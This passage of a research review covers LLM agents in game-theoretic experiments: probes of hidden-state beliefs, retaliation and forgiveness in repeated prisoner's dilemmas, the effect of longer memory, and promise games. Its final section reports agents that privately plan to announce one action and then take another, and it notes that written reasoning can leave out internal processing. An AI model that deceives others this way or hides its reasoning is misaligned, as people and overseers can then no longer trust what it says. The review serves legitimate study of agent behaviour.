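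Qwen2.5 showed the same gap after Xie and colleagues trained it directly on the scripts' true probabilities. Its forecast error was 0.012 when the prompt gave the script's type and parameters and 0.052 when it did not. After further training with this information missing from half of the examples, the error on history alone was 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the information always present. Only forecasts of the first- and second-order scripts improved, and forecasts of the zero-order script got worse.

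### Reading estimates from hidden states

An agent's stated forecast may leave out information that the model has computed. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such information in three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. They recorded these numbers at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its action, in up to 4,000 games where they knew the true answer. Without changing the model's weights, they then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that predicts the answer, and tested it on held-out games.

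They compared the probes with the models' stated answers on five tasks. The first two were to estimate an opponent's mix of two moves from its past play and to find a game's equilibrium from its payoffs. The third was to guess an opponent's card in a simplified poker. The last two used The Chameleon, a party game in which one player must hide that it doesn't know a secret word. One task was to identify that player, and the other was to identify the word.

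The probes were more accurate on every task except the secret word. The researchers couldn't train a probe in the usual way for that task, so they compared the hidden state with the model's internal representation of each word instead.

The probes may have outperformed the models' own answers because the hidden states contain more information than those answers, but also partly because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled games while the models answered with no examples. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the raw facts of the game, such as the payoffs and past moves, instead of the hidden states. This formula did no better than chance on the equilibrium, so there the probe was using something the model had computed. It did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's mix of moves, which can be estimated by counting.

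In round 15 of games played by Llama, probes of the model's hidden state quickly learned to recover the opponent's first and most recent moves, but needed the most training to recover moves from the middle rounds. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end. They didn't test that strategy, and a move that is easier to recover doesn't necessarily have more influence on the model's choice.

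They also checked whether estimates changed as Bayes' rule requires. One prompt describes the two opponent types from the earlier example, which choose A with probabilities 0.28 and 0.63. Each A should multiply the odds on the second type by 2.25 (0.63/0.28), and each B should divide them by 1.95 (0.72/0.37). These factors are the same in every round, whether it is round 2 or round 12.

In early rounds, the estimates that the probes read from Llama changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. Later they changed too little, and in all three models the correlation between the actual and correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. The models' stated answers followed Bayes' rule less closely from the start, and they also drifted away from it over time. An agent that reacts less and less to each new move would be slow to notice that its partner had changed strategy.

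### Whether better estimates would have paid

Sobotka and colleagues then asked what the models would have earned by acting on the decoded estimates. For each of 1,000 games, they calculated the best response to the opponent's mix of moves as decoded by the probe, and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama, it achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent.

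Part of the loss came from the labels on the moves. Llama often gave move A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better choice, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. Llama still preferred the letter A when the researchers listed B first.

The 95% figure shows that the models neglected evidence in front of them. It doesn't depend on their having any hidden belief about the opponent, because a count of past moves gives the underlying estimate almost as well. A stronger sign of a gap between belief and action is that the models would also have earned higher payoffs by acting on their own stated estimates. But they had to answer with a single letter, with no room for reasoning, and a count of games with any gain doesn't show how large the gains were.

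The gap was much smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, which would have earned a higher payoff by acting on its own stated estimates in 8.5% of games with two moves and 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, stated more accurate estimates in almost all tests and mostly lacked the preference for particular letters. Their estimates still drifted from Bayes' rule, though more slowly.

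Giving the open models the probe's estimates in the prompt changed their choices but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. GPT-5.4 did make a large gain in hide-and-seek, but there the supplied beliefs were exactly correct, the model was stronger and it could reason before answering. Kang's sampling procedure avoids the problem by having separate code choose the action.

### How tit-for-tat comes to look like always defect

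Written reasoning can help an agent connect its estimate of its opponent to an action, but it can also lead the agent away from a correct estimate. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had a 14-billion-parameter model play 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five scripts, with 30 rounds per game. They questioned the model after each sentence of its reasoning. The table compares its answers before it began reasoning with its answers after it finished.

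| Opponent | Correctly identified, before → after | Probability of the best action, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Always defect | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 |

Reasoning appears to improve play against four of the five scripts, but much of the improvement comes from a general shift towards defection. Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperating with every opponent, and afterwards towards defecting against every opponent. Defecting is the best response to always cooperate, always defect and random play. It is also the best response to grim trigger once the agent has set off the punishment, and the model's probability of defecting against grim trigger was already 0.63 in the first ten rounds. Only tit-for-tat penalises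 the shift throughout. The model still distinguished between opponents to some degree, because it ended up less likely to defect against tit-for-tat than against the others.

An agent cannot tell tit-for-tat from always defect if it sees only rounds of mutual defection. Suppose the agent and a tit-for-tat player have both defected in all ten visible rounds. Always defect would have produced the same record, and so would grim trigger if the agent had defected earlier. If the agent concludes that it faces always defect, it defects again, which adds another uninformative round and pushes an older one out of view.

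One cooperative move would break this loop. With the 70% chance of continuation stated in the prompt, an agent can expect 3.3 points from continued mutual defection. It could instead cooperate once, defect in the next round and watch what the opponent does. Against always defect, it would score 1 point less. Against tit-for-tat, it would see the opponent cooperate, return to cooperating, and could expect 6.9 points in total.

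The test is worthwhile if the agent gives tit-for-tat a probability above about 22%. The model's late-game average was well above that, at 43%, but this average combines games in which the model had identified tit-for-tat with games in which it had nearly ruled that strategy out.

The model sometimes identifies its opponent correctly and then changes its answer, so missing evidence doesn't account for every error. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had named the right one earlier in its reasoning. In round 10 of one game, the probability of tit-for-tat stayed near 1 from about the 50th sentence until the 67th, when the model revisited one of its own early defections. Eight sentences later that probability was near zero, and the probability of defecting had begun to rise. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube found that when the history was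 ambiguous, recaps of past rounds displaced other reasoning and the model often retracted a correct answer late.

The 94.6% figure probably overstates how often the model had worked out the answer and then lost it. With five possible opponents and dozens of readings per round, an undecided model would also have passed through the right answer at some point. In the round-10 example, the probability of tit-for-tat swung between extremes several times. Overall, reasoning barely changed how often the model correctly identified tit-for-tat, so it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

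The order of events within the reasoning suggests that the agent's estimate of its opponent shapes its action. Against every script, changes in the estimate predicted later changes in the probability of defecting better than the reverse. The estimate typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against always defect and 88% against tit-for-tat, while the action settled only at about 98%.

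The researchers also used a method that estimates, from the model's middle layers, which words it is inclined to produce later. Words such as "punish" and "retaliate" appeared among the top 20 candidates in 71% of rounds without ever appearing in the written reasoning. They were more common against random play, tit-for-tat and grim trigger than against the two scripts that always make the same move. This suggests that the written reasoning leaves out some of the model's processing about punishment. But with 20 candidates at every position, a related word can easily turn up without affecting the decision.

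### Does a probe show a belief that the model uses?

A probe can find information in a hidden state even if nothing later in the model uses it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) defines probes as tests of what a model represents, whether or not it uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) states the objection in its title. A probe may also succeed by picking up surface features or memorised answers. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this long-standing criticism, but also cites evidence that the directions probes find often control a model's output.

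Other work makes it more plausible that models track hidden facts about whatever produces their input. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from simple random processes with hidden states, so the researchers knew the correct belief about the hidden state at every point. Linear probes recovered these beliefs from ordinary language models.

The researchers also checked whether the models might be tracking only the probability of the next symbol, just as an agent might represent only an opponent's next move and not its type. For one process, information about the hidden state was interchangeable with the next-symbol probabilities, and there the probes correctly found nothing beyond those probabilities. This control addresses the concern that the probes detect only surface features, but it doesn't show whether the models use the information the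 probes find.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its hidden state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the action changes. Sobotka and colleagues added a direction found by a probe to the hidden state, to represent an opponent playing a different strategy. They then compared the model's choices with those it made when the opponent actually played that strategy. In the repeated games, adding the direction brought the choices closer in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in the poker game, the result was close to chance.

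The probes' directions therefore influence the models' behaviour only weakly. The models may hold an accurate belief and use it badly, or their choices may depend on a more widely spread representation that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues reply that in either case the model had accurate information available and failed to use it. That is a fair defence of their payoff comparison, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that defects against tit-for-tat does so despite a correct opponent model or because it never had one that could affect its choice.

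An agent can also respond well without identifying its opponent. When Sobotka and colleagues described two types of opponent only by their payoffs, the probes were least accurate at identifying the type, sometimes performing near chance. Yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in that condition, more often than when the prompt spelled out each type's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model responded directly to the payoffs and past moves.

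In other settings too, models do not always act on their stated beliefs. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) measured how far models' stated beliefs were from those that equilibrium play would justify, at every decision in games with hidden information, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away, only somewhat better than the 0.34 to 0.35 that results from treating every possibility as equally likely. In decisions where the models' actions responded to the situation, the actions of a Qwen model and a Mistral model matched their stated beliefs more often than chance, by 0.19 and 0.17. A third model, OLMo, showed no such link.

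In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), gpt-oss-20b moved around a grid with no opponent. In three examples selected by the researchers, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, then tried to move that way anyway. A model can therefore fail to act on a belief even when it isn't reasoning about other agents.

Probing requires access to hidden states, so the direct evidence on internal beliefs comes from open models of at most 70 billion parameters. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, researchers can only study what the models state and how they play, and the results are better on both. The games are also very simple. In Sobotka and colleagues' repeated games, the opponents ignored the agent's moves and most games had only two actions, so a crude estimate of the opponent was often enough to choose the right action. Xie and colleagues propose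 tasks in which an agent that tracks its opponent's beliefs would act differently from one that only reacts to recent moves and rewards.

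## Repeated two-player games between agents: retaliation, forgiveness and memory

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) shaped research on repeated games between agents. GPT-4 did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but after its partner defected once, it kept defecting, as in the grim trigger strategy. The games were short, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Researchers have since examined whether such harshness is common to language models and whether a longer record of past rounds increases or reduces it.

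### How the model families retaliated in 2025

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, compared models from rival companies in seven tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten scripts and two language models. In each of five phases, every player met every other player, and then strategies that scored above average gained copies at the expense of the rest. The models saw up to 20 past moves and the probability that the match would end after each round. They wrote a short rationale before every move, nearly 32,000 in all.

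That probability was 10%, 25% or 75%, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Tit-for-tat can deter a self-interested player from defecting only if δ is at least 2/3, so such a player should mostly cooperate with reciprocators in the first two settings and defect in the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much like this, cooperating 85%, 77% and 2% of the time. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88%, 87% and 96% of the time. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

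The table gives each model's forgiveness rate, meaning how often it cooperated immediately after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. The players in the last column were three language models, a random player and a script that uses Bayes' rule.

| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% | 10%, mostly language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 18.5% | 16.7% | 47.3% |
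| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | – | 62.6% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns "strategic fingerprints". GPT-4o mini ranks above Gemini in every column, but the rates are less stable. With the same prompt, GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often among language models as among scripts, so a forgiveness rate depends partly on who defected. The 16.7% comes from only six cases, and each tournament ran once.

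OpenAI models retaliated against 76% of defections when their rationales discussed the opponent, and against none when they did not. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the rationale produces the move, but a model already inclined to cooperate might have less reason to mention the opponent. An arithmetic mistake is better evidence for their conclusion. In the 75% tournament, Gemini calculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33, and it cooperated, which it otherwise almost never did in that tournament.

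### What later models kept and lost

Affonso compared 25 models on competition, coordination and cooperation. The standard deviation of the models' scores was 6% of the mean for coordination and 11% for depth of strategic reasoning. But cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted it better than its size or generation did. The similarity in competitive games is somewhat coarse, though, because a model can split its play evenly between two moves and still make them in a predictable order. Affonso reports play close to equilibrium in matching pennies, the same kind of game as the hide-and-seek in which scripts beat several models.

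Cooperation fell across OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash series, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. The picture of OpenAI's models as the trusting ones therefore no longer holds. Gemini models are still reluctant to forgive, as the next table shows. Newer Claude models still forgive more often than Gemini, but at a far lower rate than Claude 3 Haiku did.

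| Model | Cooperates after the other player cooperated | Cooperates after the other player defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso compares Claude's pattern to tit-for-tat and Gemini's to grim trigger. The right-hand column can't be used to tell these strategies apart, because both defect in the round after a defection. They differ only after the other player returns to cooperating, when tit-for-tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting. The left-hand column gives slight evidence of this difference, but the Gemini 3 models also defect in the last of ten rounds, which by itself limits them to about 89% even against a partner that always cooperates.

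Better evidence comes from a tournament without a fixed last round. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called the Trust Game. Each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner loses 1. The paper prints ten matches between Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In five matches, neither model defected. In the other five, DeepSeek defected in round 1 and cooperation never recovered for more than a round.

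In one of those matches, DeepSeek cooperated in rounds 2, 4 and 6 and defected in the rest, while Gemini cooperated in round 1 and then defected five times. Across the five matches where cooperation broke down, Gemini had five chances to cooperate in the round after DeepSeek returned to cooperation. It did so once, whereas tit-for-tat would have done so every time. Ten matches are a small sample, but they fit grim trigger better than tit-for-tat. They also show how much an opening defection can reduce payoffs. In a six-round match that began with a defection, each player earned 2 points, whereas steady cooperation would have earned each of them 12.

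Over the whole tournament, Qwen3-Max averaged 1.867 points per round and GPT-5 Mini 1.836. They were the only two of the six models to outscore both simple scripts, grim trigger (1.811) and tit-for-tat (1.782). DeepSeek came last with 1.648.

Some of Affonso's comparisons are between models that faced different opponents. The 16 cheaper models played one another as well as scripts, five times for each pairing, while the nine frontier models played only scripts, once each. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% to 40% of the time and the larger Claude models 69% to 72%. Affonso takes this as a sign that cooperation grows with capability, but the gap could partly reflect the difference in opponents. The fall among OpenAI's Mini models and the rise among Google's Flash models don't have this problem.

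### Announced final rounds

Affonso's prompt stated that the game would last ten rounds, while Yue and colleagues gave only the probability of another round. This may explain why the two studies got such different results for GPT-5 Mini. It cooperated 6.3% of the time in Affonso's games, but its average of 1.836 points in Yue and colleagues' Trust Game would be hard to reach without cooperating in most rounds. A model that defects for ten rounds may be reasoning backwards from the known last round, and it may cooperate when it doesn't know which round is last. The studies also differ in wording, opponents and the games they pool, so a test of this explanation would need to hold those constant and change only what the model is told about the game's length.

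Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in round 10. The best response to tit-for-tat or grim trigger is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32 points, while steady cooperation earns 30. Affonso compares this to a known result in game theory, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end.

Claude Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation in round 10 is well above the 10% to 20% typical of people in announced final rounds. Affonso suggests that training may have made cooperation an end in itself for Claude, but allows that the model may not reason backwards about cooperation. A simpler explanation that also fits the numbers is that Claude treated round 10 like any other round. At the rates in the table above, it would then cooperate about 57% of the time if about 60% of its opponents had cooperated in round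 9.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that agents consistently defect near the known end of a repeated game, across models and languages.

### A betrayal set by the experimenters

In ordinary matches between agents, a defection may be a response to something that happened earlier. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, removed this uncertainty by taking control of one player partway through a match. In their game, each player chooses an output, and each unit earns 15 minus the total output of both, so a player producing *x* against *y* earns *x*(15 − *x* − *y*). If each player maximises only its own profit, both produce 5 and each earns 25. If both limit output to 3.75, each earns 28.1.

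Two Gemini agents each started with an output of 5. One dropped to 4 in round 2, the other followed a round later, and both had reached 3.75 by round 5. The researchers then raised the opponent's output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, and cut it to 2.5 in the next round.

| Round | Opponent's output | Agent's output | Opponent's profit | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
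| 6 | 5.625 | 5.0 | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 21.9 | 32.8 |

The players are supposed to move at the same time, so the agent should have been able to respond to a move only in the next round. Yao and colleagues nevertheless pair each reply with the move that prompted it, and the profits reported here use the same pairing.

Three quarters of the agent's output increase in round 6 served its own profit, although the increase also looks like punishment. The agent's most profitable reply to an output of 5.625 was 4.69. Going from 4.69 to 5.0 reduced the agent's profit by 0.1 points and the opponent's by 1.8. Even that last step may not have been a deliberate penalty, because 5.0 is the equilibrium output that both players had started with.

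The agent forgave its opponent in round 7 by returning to an output of 3.75. It gave up more than 6 points by doing so, because it could have earned 39.1 by producing 6.25 against the opponent's 2.5. However, the opponent had first cut its output well below the cooperative level, which reduced its own payoff. The test doesn't show whether the opponent could have restored cooperation by simply returning to 3.75.

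Yao and colleagues describe such behaviour with two numbers. They suppose that the agent maximises its own profit, plus θ times the opponent's profit, minus γ/2 times the squared gap between the two outputs. They read θ as trust and γ as the strength of punishment. At the agent's chosen output, a small change should bring no gain, which gives the condition

15 − 2*x* − *y* − θ*y* − γ(*x* − *y*) = 0.

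In round 2, with outputs of 4 and 5 and γ set to zero, θ is 0.4. By round 5, θ is 1, so the agent weighs the opponent's profit as much as its own. In round 6, setting θ to zero gives γ = 1.

These values restate the outputs in other terms. Each round gives one equation for two unknowns, so many pairs fit equally well. In round 6, γ = 0 and θ = −0.11 also satisfy the condition, and that pair would describe an agent that enjoys the opponent's losses and doesn't care about equal outputs. For round 7, Yao and colleagues report θ = 1 and γ = 0, but with outputs of 3.75 and 2.5 these values make the left-hand side of the condition 2.5 instead of zero. They would fit if the opponent had produced 3.75. With the opponent's actual output, θ would have to be 2 if γ is zero.

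They also propose rules for how θ and γ change from round to round. The rule for trust, θ, multiplies the share of rounds remaining by a penalty for the opponent's last deviation. In a ten-round game, this would limit trust to about 0.6 in round 5, when the fitted value is 1, and trust would fall over the early rounds, when the fitted value rises. The researchers derived these rules from the agents' written reasoning and fitted them to the same matches. To count as a mechanism, the rules would have to predict moves in matches left out of the fit. Until someone tests that, θ and γ only describe the fitted curve.

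The prompt may also account for some of the behaviour. Yao and colleagues published a prompt for cooperative play in a companion bidding game, which instructs the agent to match low bids and to punish exploitation by bidding high in the next round. If the prompt for the quantity game gave similar advice, the agents retaliated partly because they were instructed to.

### The memory curse

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues had copies of one model play each other in four games, with two or three players. Each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. The prompt stated this probability and asked for long-run reward. They varied the visible history in nine steps from 0 to 80 rounds, and ran each setting three times with each of seven open models. Cooperation declined as the history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or above in the other 10.

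The averages hide large differences, as a few of the combinations show.

| Game and model | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 99% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust game, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 100% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
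| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 73% | 75% | 23% | 4% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they could see at least one past round. Llama 3.3 70B was one of them, but it almost stopped cooperating in the trust game. The effect of memory therefore depends on the combination of model and game.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in cooperation to a loss of forward-looking reasoning. They counted words in the agents' written reasoning and found that, as the history grew, the frequency of words about betrayal and risk barely changed, while words about trust and lasting cooperation became rarer, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. These counts are weak evidence for the cause, because agents that have stopped cooperating will write less about cooperation, so the change in wording could be a result of the decline.

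The researchers therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on reasoning from the public goods game, selected for its long-term outlook. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to 100% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in a third game that it had not trained on. But 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the training could partly have taught cooperation itself. The model also played only copies of itself in these tests, so one that had learned to cooperate with everybody would have scored just as well. A match against an opponent that always defects would test whether the model cooperates unconditionally.

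Pairings with unequal memory give clearer evidence. In the trust game, an agent that saw two rounds of history played one that saw eighty, so both records came from the same match. The agent with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout. In a three-player game, a single agent with a long record also reduced the whole group's earnings.

Showing an agent only a few past rounds can have the same effect as forgiveness, because old defections drop out of view. If an agent sees two rounds, two rounds of mutual cooperation are enough to remove an earlier defection from view, while an agent that sees 80 rounds needs 80. The influence of old defections would also explain why written reasoning often made outcomes worse, since it gives models more room to consider them. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 7% of trust-game rounds when it reasoned in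 writing and in all of them when it only gave its answer. However, Liu and colleagues chose this game because it showed the largest effect for that model, and some results point the other way. In the same game, Gemma 3 12B earned little more than the mutual-defection payoff without written reasoning and clearly more with it.

With no history, most models defected in most rounds, because players cannot reward or punish moves they have no record of. A short window can also leave out the start of a conflict, as it did for the model that mistook tit-for-tat for always defect. An eighty-round window fills with defections more slowly, but then stays full for a long time.

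Liu and colleagues suggest that agents should summarise their history or forget parts of it selectively. A useful summary would record who defected first and whether the partner ever returned to cooperation, because these facts distinguish tit-for-tat from harsher retaliatory strategies. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people also cooperated less when their memory was too long.

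When Yue and colleagues varied the chance of another round from 70% to 95%, most models earned the most per round at 92.5%, or about 13 rounds on average, and some did worse beyond that. With their payoffs, the threat of retaliation under either grim trigger or tit-for-tat is enough to sustain cooperation once the chance of another round reaches 1/3, so a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate less in longer matches. Their agents saw the full history, and more rounds also mean more chances for a first defection that nobody forgives.

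### Copies that act together

In the prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same moment, which ruined their total rewards. Anthropic gives no figures, but it attributes the result to a general tendency of agents with the same weights, the same software and similar context to make the same choice. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave a piece of shared work the same name.

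Identical play matters more here than in a test of skill, because a player earns the 5 points for defecting only if the other player cooperates in that round. If one copy concludes that it should defect in round 9, the others do too, and each earns 1 point instead of 5. The same uniformity can protect cooperation, which is probably part of why so many copies in the memory experiments never defected. Results from copies are therefore more extreme in both directions than results from a mixed population would be.

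In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel tested what makes a model treat a copy of itself differently. They found that models respond to the belief that the other player will choose as they do. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy.

### Famous games and the wording of prompts

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games, so a model may recite advice about it instead of reasoning. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that reciting would not help in their study, because the models faced random endings and opponents that no published tournament had included. But a model could also have learned from the literature that cooperation fails when the future is short, which would lead it to switch to defection at 75%, as Gemini did. In the rationale with the arithmetic mistake,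 Gemini named tit-for-tat and praised it in Axelrod's terms, as nice, retaliatory and forgiving. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with neutral letters but kept the standard payoffs in the prompt, and a model can recognise the game from those. Less familiar payoffs and disguised stories would be a harder test. Affonso had planned cover stories, altered goals and assigned personalities, but did not run them at scale.

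Changes in wording alone can substantially change the results. *Playing games with Large language models* (2025) found that prompt design shifted outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma between cooperation and competition. According to *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, linguistic framing sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked models to write complete strategies instead of single moves, and the format of the request affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better. In Yao and colleagues' games, agents told to maximise profit in the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over all rounds changed their output only slowly, and advice about the gains from lower bids led to cooperation.

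Llama 3.3 70B behaved very differently in two studies. In Affonso's ten-round games, it cooperated less after cooperation than after defection, a pattern that matches no known strategy. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in effectively every round with any history visible. There it played against a copy of itself, the match had no fixed end, and the prompt asked for long-run reward. A model's retaliation profile therefore depends on the prompt and the opponents. Most of these prompts are also simpler than the conditions in which agents work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of strategic behaviour have typically used plain models that follow a script in the prompt, without tools or added reasoning systems.

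Za, Panos and Čuhel tried to use such profiles for prediction. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that the same instruction to be "rational" moved some models in opposite directions, so an operator can't assume that one phrase will steer every agent alike. They observed each model in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios, then forecast its behaviour in held-out scenarios. On average, the forecasts explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.51), and the best had an R² of 0.70.

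That is a lot of information from so few observations, and an operator could use it to identify a model that tends to exploit or never forgives. But half the variation is unexplained, so the operator couldn't use it to predict what the model will do after one particular defection. The calibration would also need repeating with every new version, since cooperation changed so much between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini.

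## Games with promises and hidden roles: lies, exposure, reputation and coalitions

In a plain prisoner's dilemma, an agent learns about its partner only from the partner's moves. If agents can also talk, they can make promises, break them, accuse one another and agree to favour particular players. Game theorists call messages *cheap talk* when they don't directly affect payoffs and don't bind the sender. In a single round, the listener learns little from a promise to cooperate, because a player that plans to defect also benefits from being believed. Over several rounds, agents can compare each other's promises with their later moves.

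### Announcing one action and taking another

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan of what it intended to do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and finally chose their real actions. After seeing all the actions and payoffs, each agent gave every other agent a trust score from 1 (certain to lie or defect) to 5 (reliably follows through). These scores and a short assessment of each agent went into the next round's planning prompt.

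In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 points and costs 2, and an expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment and only 1.2 to the diner's share of the bill, so a diner always earns more by switching. But if everyone orders the expensive dish, each diner earns 2 points, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap one. A single diner who orders the expensive dish while the rest order the cheap one earns 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each.

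The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups made up of a single model. Each entry covers 20 runs of ten rounds.

| Game | Choice | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home; going pays only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish; the lake collapses if the average exceeds 3 | 74% | 54% | 10% |
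| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not; everyone loses 5 points if nobody does | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | Pay 0 to 5 tokens into a shared pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5; the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Every model was honest in some cases and dishonest in others. Claude always did what it announced in Weakest Link, where lying brings no gain. If the other four agents choose an effort of 5, an agent that chooses anything lower reduces its own payoff. The Claude agents earned the maximum of 5 points in every round. The GPT and Llama agents, which didn't always keep their word, averaged 0.6 and 2.4 points.

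In the Volunteer's Dilemma, copies of the same model can all lose points by trusting promises that none of them keeps. A volunteer earns nothing, and the others earn 1 point each if somebody volunteers. In the first round, 98% of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer and then left it to the others. Nobody volunteered in any of the 20 runs, so every agent lost 5 points. From the second round on, the Llama groups mostly made small gains.

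### Broken announcements are not all alike

GPT and Llama agents broke their announcements about equally often in the Diner's Dilemma, but in opposite directions. The GPT agents all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 points, close to the maximum that five diners can each earn. An agent that always does the opposite of what it announces is as predictable as an honest one, yet the Llama agents gave one another an average trust score of 1.07.

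In the games with six options, any difference between what an agent announces and what it does counts as a broken announcement, even if it announces 3 fish and catches 2.

Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from what it announced. In the cases where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were premeditated. The share was much lower elsewhere. For GPT-5.2, it was about a third in El Farol Bar and 4.5% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the model mostly announced its real plan and then did something else.

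The planning prompt may have encouraged these planned lies, because its separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say suggest that the two can differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

### Promises that the agent did not make

A companion study of single-round games seems to show the reverse, that agents break promises without thinking about them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the same six games, but assigned the agent's announcement in the prompt. For example, they told an agent that it had announced a catch of 2 fish and that two others had announced 4 each, then asked for its actual catch and a brief reason. The models broke the assigned promise in 56.6% of cases.

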